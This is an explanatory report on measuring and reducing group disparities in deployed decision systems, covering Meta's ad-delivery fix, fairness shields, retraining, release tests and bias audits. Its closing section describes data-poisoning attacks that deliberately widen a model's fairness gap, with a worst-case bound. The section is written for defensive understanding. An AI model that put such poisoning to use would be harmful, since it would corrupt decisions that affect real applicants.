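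In the United States, using group membership when making a decision can be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and a lender that set a lower threshold for Black applicants would refuse some white applicants with the same scores as Black applicants it approved. Since 1991, federal law has explicitly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Cancelling results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because of their racial pattern. Repairing a faulty income feed for every applicant does not raise this problem, even if group B benefits most.

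### Recalibrating scores

To recalibrate a model, the lender replaces each score with the repayment rate it now observes among people with that score. In the recession described earlier, the rate for applicants with a score of 0.5 drops to 39% in group B and stays at 50% in group A.

Recalibrating each group separately would therefore make the lender refuse applicants in group B with a score of 0.5, which widens the gap in approvals and uses group membership again. If the lender pools the groups, the new score for these applicants is 0.42 in both groups, because about three-quarters of them are in group B. No decision changes, because 0.42 is still above the threshold of 0.4. The score is also now too low for group A and slightly too high for group B. Recalibration is an unreliable way to narrow a gap in decisions, and is most useful where people act on the probability itself, as doctors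 may.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) changes who sees an advertisement while the advertisement is running. Meta agreed to build it in June 2022, when the US Department of Justice filed and settled a lawsuit over housing advertisements. The department alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by characteristics such as race and sex, and that its algorithms affected groups differently. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. The company's report *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) says that it launched VRS for US housing advertisements in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit advertisements that October.

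*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how VRS compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who has seen this particular advertisement. Meta measures both in impressions, counting every time an advertisement appears to someone. It then adds up the differences between each group's shares of the two audiences, halves the total, and calls the result the variance.

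Suppose Black, Hispanic, white and other users account for 20%, 20%, 50% and 10% of the eligible audience's impressions, but 12%, 18%, 60% and 10% of the advertisement's. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 percentage points, so Meta would have to shift a tenth of the impressions between groups to make the audiences match, which is a variance of 10%.

The adjustment has three steps.

1. VRS totals the impressions so far by sex, which users state themselves, and by race, which Meta estimates from surnames and addresses with BISG. It adds noise to protect privacy.
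2. When the advertisement could appear to a particular user, a model receives a numerical summary of that user and the latest variance, but not the user's race or sex. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance.
3. VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid accordingly, and the advertisement competes in Meta's auction for the space.

The auction ranks advertisements by bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score. An advertisement with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05 scores 0.25 and loses to a rival that scores 0.28. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the score rises to 0.29 and the advertisement wins. Withholding race from the model avoids an explicitly racial rule for each user, but the numerical summary may contain enough clues about race to have a similar effect.

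The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance had to stay within 10% and within 5%. Every four months, Meta reported its results to Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent. These are the figures Guidehouse verified for January to April and May to August 2024.

| Share of housing advertisements within the limit | Target | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
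|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
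| Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so the match is weaker evidence than it sounds. The review found that a software problem in early 2024 had made some samples of the eligible audience too small, and that Meta had left out some housing advertisements that also carried another label, such as credit. Meta still met every target after Guidehouse allowed for these faults.

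### Independent tests of VRS

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements. They ran each for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and labelled one in each pair as housing to switch VRS on. The advertisements were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing advertisement. The audiences came from North Carolina voter files and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

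In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. The variance by sex was usually below 5% even without VRS. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average audience of the advertisements that VRS had adjusted, which almost guarantees that VRS will look accurate. But the raw audiences also changed, with Black users making up 60–65% of the audience for the hair product without VRS and 43–44% with it.

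VRS reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups compared saw the advertisement less often, so VRS had evened out exposure partly by lowering it for both. VRS had much less effect when Imana and colleagues labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer. Black users still made up 55–60% of the audience, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta had extended VRS to those categories voluntarily, without the settlement's targets.

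The targets also leave gaps. Because they count impressions, Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman and record no variance. They also give an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues calculated from public data on political advertisements that a platform exempting the largest 19% of advertisements would exempt 79% of impressions, though they do not show that Meta did this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations such as race and sex. Ebadolahi wants platforms to measure the number of people reached and publish enough data for independent audits.

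Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each group. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person, so fairer delivery need not shrink the audience as much as VRS does. But the method targets people openly by race, so a platform that adopted it for housing or jobs would face the same legal objection as separate thresholds.

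Court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The settlement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) bound Meta only for its term. Unless the court extended it, Meta has since been free to change or drop VRS, provided it obeys the Fair Housing Act. The Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of which ends with August 2024. Meta's own page of updates stops in December 2023. Neither page reports results for the last 22 months of oversight, so it is unclear whether VRS met its targets in that period or is still running.

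### Runtime shields

VRS changes an advertisement's odds in an auction. A runtime shield goes further by reversing individual decisions to keep the disparity over a whole sequence of decisions within a bound. An ordinary threshold cannot guarantee this. If the lender sets its thresholds for an average ratio of exactly 0.8, chance alone will push the ratio below 0.8 in about half of all months.

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to calculate in advance when to reverse a system's decisions. Suppose a lender's approval rates for different groups must be within 10 percentage points of each other after 100 applicants. The calculation starts after the last applicant, giving each possible sequence of decisions a penalty of zero if it meets the limit and an infinite penalty if it does not. It then works backwards to the first applicant, comparing at each step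 the penalty for keeping each possible decision with the penalty for reversing it. The calculation takes about a second because it tracks only how many people from each group have applied and how many have been approved.

In simulations with standard datasets, models without a shield broke the limit on selection rates in 44% of cases and the limit on true positive rates in 65%, while models with a shield never broke either. With a limit of 10 points on selection rates, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. Limiting true positive rates could reduce accuracy far more, by over 50% on a set of German credit records. It also requires knowing the true outcome for everyone, including people the lender refused.

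A shield that keeps within its limit in every period can still exceed it over the whole run. Suppose one member of group A and 49 of group B apply first, and the lender refuses them all. Then 49 members of A and one of B apply, and it approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period, but over both periods the lender has approved 98% of group A and 2% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore also designed a dynamic shield, which replans for each period, taking earlier decisions into account.

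These shields may do nothing for a long time and then reverse every decision that would break the limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace this with a random nudge. When the gap is too wide, the shield reverses a decision that would widen it further with some probability, and that probability grows with the gap. If d is the system's own gap and m the gap the designer wants in the long run, the probability has to equal

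(d − m) / (1 + d)

when the gap reaches m. For the lender, d is 0.12. To bring the gap down to 0.05, the shield must reverse 6.25% of approvals in group A and 6.25% of refusals in group B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that means 35 approvals become refusals and 35 refusals become approvals. The selection rates settle at 52.5% and 47.5%, and the shield has changed 3.5% of all decisions.

Most of those 70 reversals turn a correct decision into a wrong one, because the shield does not use the scores. About 30 of the 35 people it refuses in group A would have repaid, and about 30 of the 35 it approves in group B would default. A lender could do less damage by reversing only borderline decisions. The earlier shields allow for this by assigning a penalty to each reversal, but Cano and colleagues tested them only with equal penalties.

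The energy shield guarantees that the gap converges to m in the long run if the system's approval rates stay constant. In the short run, it guarantees that the gap stays within a wider range with high probability. The general formula for the short-run risk is very conservative. With a target of 5 points and a permitted range of 15 points either way, the lender would need about 30,000 decisions to bring the calculated risk down to 1%. A direct calculation gives tighter figures for the early decisions. If retraining or a change in applicants alters the approval rates, the shield can no longer guarantee a particular gap.

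Cano and colleagues compared three shields on sequences of 500 people, with a limit of 15 points. The energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The static shield repeats the same plan every 50 people.

| Shield | Average final gap in selection rates | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 25 |
| Static | 3.6 points | 24 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 6 |

An organisation that only has to satisfy the limit would prefer the dynamic shield, which reverses a quarter as many decisions. All of these results come from simulations. In real lending or hiring, the organisation would also have to justify the shield to the people it affects. Two applicants with the same record could get different answers because of who applied before them or a random draw, and their group membership would affect which answer each received.

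### Sending cases to people

A loan officer can consider information the model never received, such as the self-employed applicant's missing income. If officers approved eight applicants in group B who would all repay, the ratio would reach 0.8 and precision would rise to 73.2%, whereas approving eight at random lowers precision.

But reviewing both groups the same way can widen the gap between them. Suppose officers review everyone with a score of 0.3 and approve a tenth of them in each group. That adds 38 approvals in group A and 12 in group B, because group A has more applicants just below the threshold. The ratio falls from 0.786 to 0.756. The officers also have to read 500 applications, a quarter of the total.

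Studies of real overrides have found mixed results. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a tool's risk score when deciding which reports of suspected child neglect or abuse to investigate. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the score alone, but was 9 points with the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they weighed the whole case and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

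In Kentucky, by contrast, racial disparities in bail grew after a 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges could override the default, and Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that they did so more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the default more often. Green and Chen (2019) found a similar pattern in an online experiment, where using a risk score led members of the public to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones.

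The difference may be because the workers in Allegheny County had relevant information that the score lacked, but that is hard to establish from two settings. A deployer can measure the effect in its own system by calculating each disparity from the model's recommendations and again from the final decisions. Cano and colleagues suggest that a shield could correct recommendations before a person sees them. The shield's guarantee would then cover only the recommendations, because the person could still undo the correction.

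### Returning to an earlier version, or switching off

If the gap opened when the lender installed an update, the lender can reinstall the previous version. This rollback requires the old model file and the thresholds, instructions and data software that went with it. The old version may have a different bias, so the lender should first run recent applications through it and compare the groups' results. A rollback does not help when the gap comes from a change in the world. In the recession example, the older model would be scoring the same applicants, with the same fall in repayment.

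A lender that rents a language model may be unable to roll back to an earlier version, since providers withdraw old models, as Facchini found. Deployers who need that option have to secure it in the contract or keep a second model ready.

Rolling back or repairing a system does not reverse the decisions it has already made. The lender can use the version number in its log to find every applicant refused by a faulty release and reconsider their applications.

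Switching the system off is the most severe response, and it makes sense when errors are serious and nobody can explain them. But the organisation then needs another way to make the decisions, which may be worse. Cook County's older method of valuing homes, for example, was worse for owners of cheap homes in Chicago. An organisation should therefore test its manual process for disparities while the system is still running and there is time to do so.

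## Retraining a model and testing whether the update reduced bias

Retraining changes the model itself, whereas thresholds, shields and staff reviews work around its errors. The organisation decides when to retrain, chooses and repairs the data, sets a training objective, tests the new model against the old one and releases it in stages. At each step, a choice that improves average performance can leave a smaller group worse off.

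### When to retrain

An organisation can retrain a model on a fixed schedule, when a monitor raises an alarm, or after an event such as the repair of a data feed. Fixed schedules are the industry standard, according to *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026). Most models stay the same between retrainings, but some systems learn continuously, adjusting the model slightly after every new case. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reported that health care still relied mainly on static models.

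Dasari compared three triggers for retraining a model, each of which could retrain it only a limited number of times. The tests used simulated data and two real datasets, one of them about 1.35 million loans from the online lender LendingClub. Partway through each stream of cases, the relationship between features and outcomes changed. The table gives accuracy on the loans after the change.

| Trigger | Static model | Continuously updated model |
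|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Error rate above a limit | 66.7% | 71.3% |
| Statistical drift alarm | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 71.5% |

The schedule worked best for static models. On the simulated data, random variation often triggered the error limit and used up the retrainings before the change came, while the drift alarm tended to miss gradual changes. Continuously updated models did about as well with no retraining. However, Dasari assumed that every outcome arrives immediately. A lender that waits a year for repayment records cannot update its model after each decision, and an alarm based on errors would come late.

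*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared policies for updating a model over nine annual periods. The policy that responded to alarms retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, at about a quarter of the cost of rolling retraining. Its model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 64.1% of the time, compared with 66.1% under rolling retraining. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes retraining when keeping the old model is expected to cost more than replacing it.

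All of these triggers can miss harm to a small group, because such harm barely changes the overall figures. Continual training does not solve the problem either. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of faked face images on 11 datasets in the order they appeared. The best methods for preserving earlier learning kept average accuracy at about 88% to 93%, but continual training mostly widened the gaps between groups defined by sex, age and skin tone. The scarcity of some groups in the data did not fully explain the wider gaps.

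### Ten years of updates in veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how updates aimed at the whole population affect groups within it. They used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained separate models on the 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then applied two versions of each model to the later operations. They left one version unchanged and updated the other whenever a drift detector found that its overall calibration had worsened. This happened twice for death, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The updates recalibrated the risk scores without refitting the underlying model.

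Updating improved overall performance more than fairness. It kept the scores for death and pneumonia well calibrated and restored calibration and accuracy for readmission. Without updating, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models, but updating affected the gap differently in each.

| Model | Accuracy gap between women and men after updating |
|---|---|
| Readmission | Returned to near its original size |
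| Death | Widened less than in the unchanged model |
| Pneumonia | Widened about as much as in the unchanged model |

The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The updated model also had a wider calibration gap between men and women than the unchanged model, because updating improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations. The unchanged model's gap had narrowed because its scores had become less reliable for men, so few people would want to return to it.

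The results also depend on the measure. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its true positive rate was 18 points lower for women. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model served women better, although it missed a larger share of pneumonia cases in women than in men.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they could compare only Black with white patients and women with men. The study also provides little evidence about full retraining or about updates designed to reduce a gap.

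### Choosing and repairing the data

Recent data reflect current conditions, but a short period contains few people from small groups. If 500 members of group B apply each year, three months of data include only about 125 of them. A lender that counts defaults within 12 months must also leave out loans less than a year old. If a recession began six months ago, the data will include some defaults that the recession caused on older loans, but no loans made since it began. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, cite a clinical study by Bilionis and colleagues in which retraining on all past data affected fairness differently from retraining on only the latest batch.

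The lender then has to repair the records. If it fixes the feed that missed self-employment income but does not correct the old entries, the new model will learn from incorrect incomes. The lender should also look for mislabelled outcomes and deliberately planted false records.

A system that works can produce misleading records for retraining. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients with high risk scores, and the care prevents complications. A model retrained on their outcomes will learn that such patients are at low risk, and the hospital may then stop giving them the care. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that this problem arises even under highly idealised conditions. One remedy is a holdout set of patients whose care the score does not influence, although withholding a useful score raises ethical problems.

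### Patients who lack the new data

An update may also add a new kind of data that exists for only some people. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), Siddappa, Raju and colleagues studied this using 78,475 emergency department visits. The original model predicted which patients the hospital would admit, using information such as age and vital signs three hours after arrival. The researchers compared two replacements, one retrained on the same kinds of data and one that also used laboratory results, which were available for 83% of visits. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk on an alert list. In the last column of the table, patients without laboratory results keep the share of the list they had under the model retrained on the same kinds of data.

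| Share of patients on the alert list | Ordinary retraining | Laboratory results added | Laboratory results added, places reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients without results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |

Adding laboratory results improved the list overall but removed nearly all the sick patients who had not yet been tested. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who look ill, so the model learned that untested patients are usually at lower risk. This is true on average, and the new model's scores for untested patients were better calibrated than before. However, the sick patients among them still fell below tested patients whose scores had risen. Withholding test status from the model reduced the loss of untested sick patients from the list but did not eliminate it.

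The result was almost the same at a second hospital, where the share of untested admitted patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. The loss affected every race, age, sex and insurance group that Siddappa and colleagues checked. Reserving places for untested patients by using a separate threshold for them reversed most or all of the loss at both hospitals. At the first hospital, it did not fully reverse the loss for Black patients, whose share on the list was 14.2% with ordinary retraining and 11.7% with reserved places.

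A lender could cause the same problem by adding rent payments or bank records that only some applicants can supply. Before releasing such an update, the lender should compare the old and new decisions for people who lack the new data, since overall test results can be excellent even when the update leaves these people worse off.

### Approving some uncertain applicants

Retraining on more data from approved applicants cannot correct a lender's mistakes about people it never approves. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argues that such a lender should learn a decision policy, which must include exploration, meaning some approvals made to find out whether the applicants repay. A lender can explore by approving a random sample of everyone it would otherwise refuse, but most of them may default.

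Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective method in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*. The model estimates each applicant's chance of repayment and a 95% confidence interval around it. Only applicants whose interval includes the approval threshold are eligible for exploration. With a threshold of 0.4, an applicant with an estimate of 0.35 ± 0.08 is eligible, while one with 0.35 ± 0.03 is not. The lender approves eligible applicants at random until it uses up its exploration budget, then uses their repayments to update the model the next quarter. Applicants from groups that lenders have often refused tend to have wider intervals, so the method can reach more of them without using group membership.

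In simulations of ten quarters of lending, Lee and colleagues found that simple exploration could improve fairness measures without reducing the lender's utility. Their measure of utility rises when the lender correctly refuses an applicant and falls when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it differs from profit. A South African lender tried a form of exploration with real customers by approving randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly missed its cut-off. The loans left borrowers better off on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the lender profited.

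Lee and colleagues also describe serious objections to random approvals. Two people with the same record can get different answers by chance, which may be illegal in some places and may seem unfair to applicants. The benefits can also be slow. Lee and colleagues cite a simulation in which policies with random approvals overtook a fixed rule only in the fiftieth round.

An alternative is to predict the missing outcomes and account for the uncertainty of these predictions during training. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* reports that in partly simulated tests, such a method did about as well as one given every true outcome. The method depends on the quality of its predictions, whereas exploration produces real repayment data.

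### Training for a smaller disparity

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so large groups have the most influence. The simplest change is to reweight the records. The lender can remove the link between group and repayment among approved applicants by giving each record a weight. That weight is the number of records with the same group and repayment outcome that would be expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

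| Approved applicants | Actual count | Expected count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 480 | 448 | 0.93 |
| Group A, defaulted | 80 | 112 | 1.40 |
| Group B, repaid | 320 | 352 | 1.10 |
| Group B, defaulted | 120 | 88 | 0.73 |

With these weights, 80% of each group appear to repay. The weighting makes sense if the difference in the records comes from past unfairness. If the groups actually repay at different rates, the new model's scores will tend to be too high for group B and too low for group A.

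Another method adds a penalty to the training objective. The lender looks for the model θ that minimises

L(θ) + λ × |gap(θ)|

where L is the average error and λ sets the importance of the gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.12, and another has an error of 0.31 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.1 the first model wins, at 0.312 against 0.315. With λ = 0.5 the second wins, at 0.335 against 0.360. A constraint sets the limit directly, by minimising L(θ) subject to |gap(θ)| ≤ ε.

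A small penalty for bias may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, averaged over ten real tasks, a model trained with a penalty weight of λ = 0.7 was almost as accurate as an ordinary one and had smaller gaps in selection rates and equalised odds. But a model can also lower its penalty by treating the better-off group worse, since that narrows the gap too.

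A worst-group objective avoids this reward. It minimises the largest of the groups' average errors:

minimise max(L_A(θ), L_B(θ))

If one model has errors of 0.20 for group A and 0.40 for group B, and another has 0.30 and 0.34, this objective selects the second. Group A's error is then 0.10 higher and group B's only 0.06 lower, which some people would consider unacceptable. But raising group A's error without lowering group B's would not improve the objective.

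These methods use group membership during training but do not need it when the lender makes a decision. However, they control the disparity only in the training data. The hiring vendor pymetrics limited adverse impact during training, yet some of its models still produced adverse impact among real applicants. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a limit on selection rates can also fail when base rates change.

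### Adjusting a language model

A deployer that rents a language model usually cannot retrain it from scratch. It may be able to tune the model on examples of good answers or on preference data, which people or another model create by comparing pairs of answers. Training on preference data makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. For example, raters could prefer reference letters that stay equally warm when only the name changes. The deployer can also change its prompt or ask the model to check and revise its own answers.

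Tuning can greatly improve test results while leaving some biased reasoning in place. *Self-Debias* (2026) tested a tuned model on 1,000 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 97.4%, and the number of wrong answers that involved stereotyped reasoning fell from about 26 to 6 (from 29.2% to 23.1% of wrong answers). But the share of all reasoning steps that contained bias fell only from 9.3% to 8.0%. A lender whose loan officers read the model's reasoning should therefore test the reasoning as well as the final answer.

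Improvements also vary between kinds of bias. In *Beyond Model Weights* (2026), tuning reduced the average bias of several language models, but the kinds of bias that were worst before tuning (age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability) largely remained the worst afterwards. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a method that steers a model's choice of words without changing the model. It also had the least success with class and disability. Some small models became much less useful under this method, probably because correcting them word by word broke up their sentences.

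Evidence is mixed on whether the gains extend to biases that the training did not cover. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Bias of kinds the training did not cover fell by up to 14.8%. Having the model revise its answers, with or without tuning, worked better than the other methods they compared. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) studied errors in models that grade answers, such as being swayed by a confident tone. Adding a second model trained to catch known grading errors made the graders do worse in five of nine tests on new kinds of error, while asking the graders to check themselves helped in all nine. These errors matter to anyone who uses a model to grade tests for bias, although they are not biases against social groups.

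None of these results shows that an improvement will last after the provider replaces the model. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) cites research in which updating a language model and the tuned additions built on it caused new errors on individual cases. Deployers should expect to repeat their tuning and bias tests with each new version.

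### The release test

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a retrained credit model can keep its accuracy while the gap in selection rates between groups widens past the limit that would have blocked its original launch. The release test should therefore check overall accuracy, the gap that prompted the retraining, each group's error rates and the results for people with missing data.

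A team should test the retrained model on data it did not use to choose that model. If it tries 50 versions and picks the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of updates that looked better in validation were no better, or were worse, on fresh data. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

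Sunaryono's remedy divides the data into three parts. A program chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It accepts the update only if the lower end of the range of plausible gains exceeds a set minimum. This reduced the share of accepted updates that were false improvements to at most 1.7%. The study measured overall performance. Differences between groups would probably be even easier to misjudge, because they are estimated from fewer people.

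Many teams release an update if they detect no significant harm. Zhang and colleagues show why this is dangerous. Suppose the lender will accept a fall of at most 2 points in group B's true positive rate, and measures a fall of 3 points with a standard error of 4. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 3.6. These teams would release the model because the range includes harmless changes, but it would fail a non-inferiority test because the range also includes falls far greater than 2 points. A smaller sample widens the range, which makes a harmful model easier to release under the teams' rule.

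Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly too harmful to one of 32 groups, with 512 test cases per group. The rule based on detecting harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Every group has to pass the non-inferiority test, so adding groups does not make it easier for a harmful model to pass. However, testing more models increases the chance that at least one harmful model passes. When they tested 100 harmful candidates without correcting for the number of attempts, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. With a correction, this fell to 3.0%.

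The stricter test needs much more data. If the old and new models are equally good for group B but disagree about 10% of its repayers, the lender needs roughly 1,550 repayers from that group for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point tolerance. This assumes both models are tested on the same people. With separate samples, the lender would need about 4,900 repayers for each model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with images of handwritten digits, the test rejected every update because there were too few cases.

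When an update fails, their procedure keeps the old model, which is safe only if the old model is acceptable. If the lender retrained because its model was rejecting too many good applicants in group B, it needs a temporary correction, such as a staff review, while it collects more data.

A model that passes can still fail in real use, so the lender should release it gradually. At first, both models can score every applicant while only the old one affects decisions. This exposes faulty inputs and changes in selection rates. The lender can then let the new model decide for a random 5% of applicants and raise the share in steps, keeping the old version ready. Such a trial is better at catching software faults than unfairness, because it may include few people from a small group. If 500 members of group B apply each year, a 5% trial will include only about two of them a month. In some fields,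 such as medical devices, a regulator may also have to approve the change or a plan for it in advance.

### Checking whether the gap really shrank

Suppose the lender's gap was 12 points before an update and 9 points a year later. The update may deserve no credit, because the old model's gap might have shrunk to 7 points over the same year as the economy recovered. Ceross and Zhu therefore compare the updated model with a frozen copy of the original, using the same people in each period:

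D = average over periods of (|updated model's gap| − |frozen model's gap|)

A negative D means that updating reduced the gap on average. In this example D is +2 for the latest period, so the update widened the gap. The comparison must use people whose data played no part in training the model or in any decision to update it. The lender also has to know their outcomes, including those of people it would normally refuse, which gives it another reason to explore by lending to some of those people.

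Absolute gaps tend to be too large in small samples. If the true gap is zero, chance might produce a difference of 2 points in favour of either group, and either one counts as a gap of 2. The error is greatest when the true gap is close to zero, so it usually differs between the two models and does not cancel out when their gaps are compared.

Ceross and Zhu give an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. The frozen model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has rates of 50% and 55%, so the true gap has risen by 5 points. But on average, a test will measure a gap of 1.99 points for the frozen model and 5.04 for the updated one, a rise of only 3.05 points. Averaging over more periods does not correct this underestimate, but using larger samples within each period does. Smaller samples make it worse. With groups of 25 and 100 people, the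 estimated rise averages less than 1 point.

The uncertainty interval can also mislead. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times and recalculates D each time. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the results. The basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to −0.4, the basic interval runs from −3.6 to −0.8. An auditor who requires a reduction of more than half a point would find the result inconclusive with the first interval but declare success with the second.

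Ceross and Zhu compared the methods in 2,000 simulated audits of true positive rates, using the same half-point margin.

| | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method gave far more correct verdicts than the percentile method, but 10.3% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 3.7% for the percentile method. In 13 audits it indicated a reduction that had not happened. Both methods used the same data and produced intervals of the same width, so the extra verdicts did not come from more data or greater precision. The basic method was more reliable in some other simulations. An organisation should therefore justify its method for its own kind of data and set the margin before it sees the results. It also has to accept that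 many audits will be inconclusive.

Even a real reduction in the gap may help nobody, because a gap also narrows when the better-served group gets worse treatment. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's true and false positive rates before and after the update. They found an example in US census data, using models that predicted employment for Black and white people in 29 states. Updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates by 0.69 points but raised the false positive rate for Black people by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same records to represent the population, they found that updating had widened the gap by 0.53 points and raised the rate for Black people by 1.06 points.

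## Protecting logs, monitors and training data from tampering and leaks

A retrained model can pass its release test and still treat people unfairly if somebody has altered the data used in the test. Tampering can be as simple as editing one number. In the earlier example, raising the lender's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 more than doubles the gap in selection rates.

Rao and colleagues count security among six kinds of monitoring for deployed AI systems. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggest that some attackers might target fairness to make a government agency's model look unfair and discredit it, while others might do so to profit from biased loan decisions. Insiders can have motives too. For example, a manager might want a fairness gap to disappear before an audit.

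### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the records a model learns from. Most early research studied attacks that make a model less accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) instead tried to widen the gap in how a model treats different groups. In tests on records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, their attacks widened the gap with a fairly modest loss of accuracy, even without access to the target model. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy changed the gap far less.

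Small groups are the most exposed. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that in the worst case an attacker can widen the gap in selection rates by

α / (2P)

without making the model any less accurate. Here α is the share of records the attacker controls, and P is the smaller group's share of the data. With 1% of the records, the attacker can add 10 percentage points to the gap if the group makes up 5% of the data, but only 1 point if it makes up half. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker still controls 1% of them.

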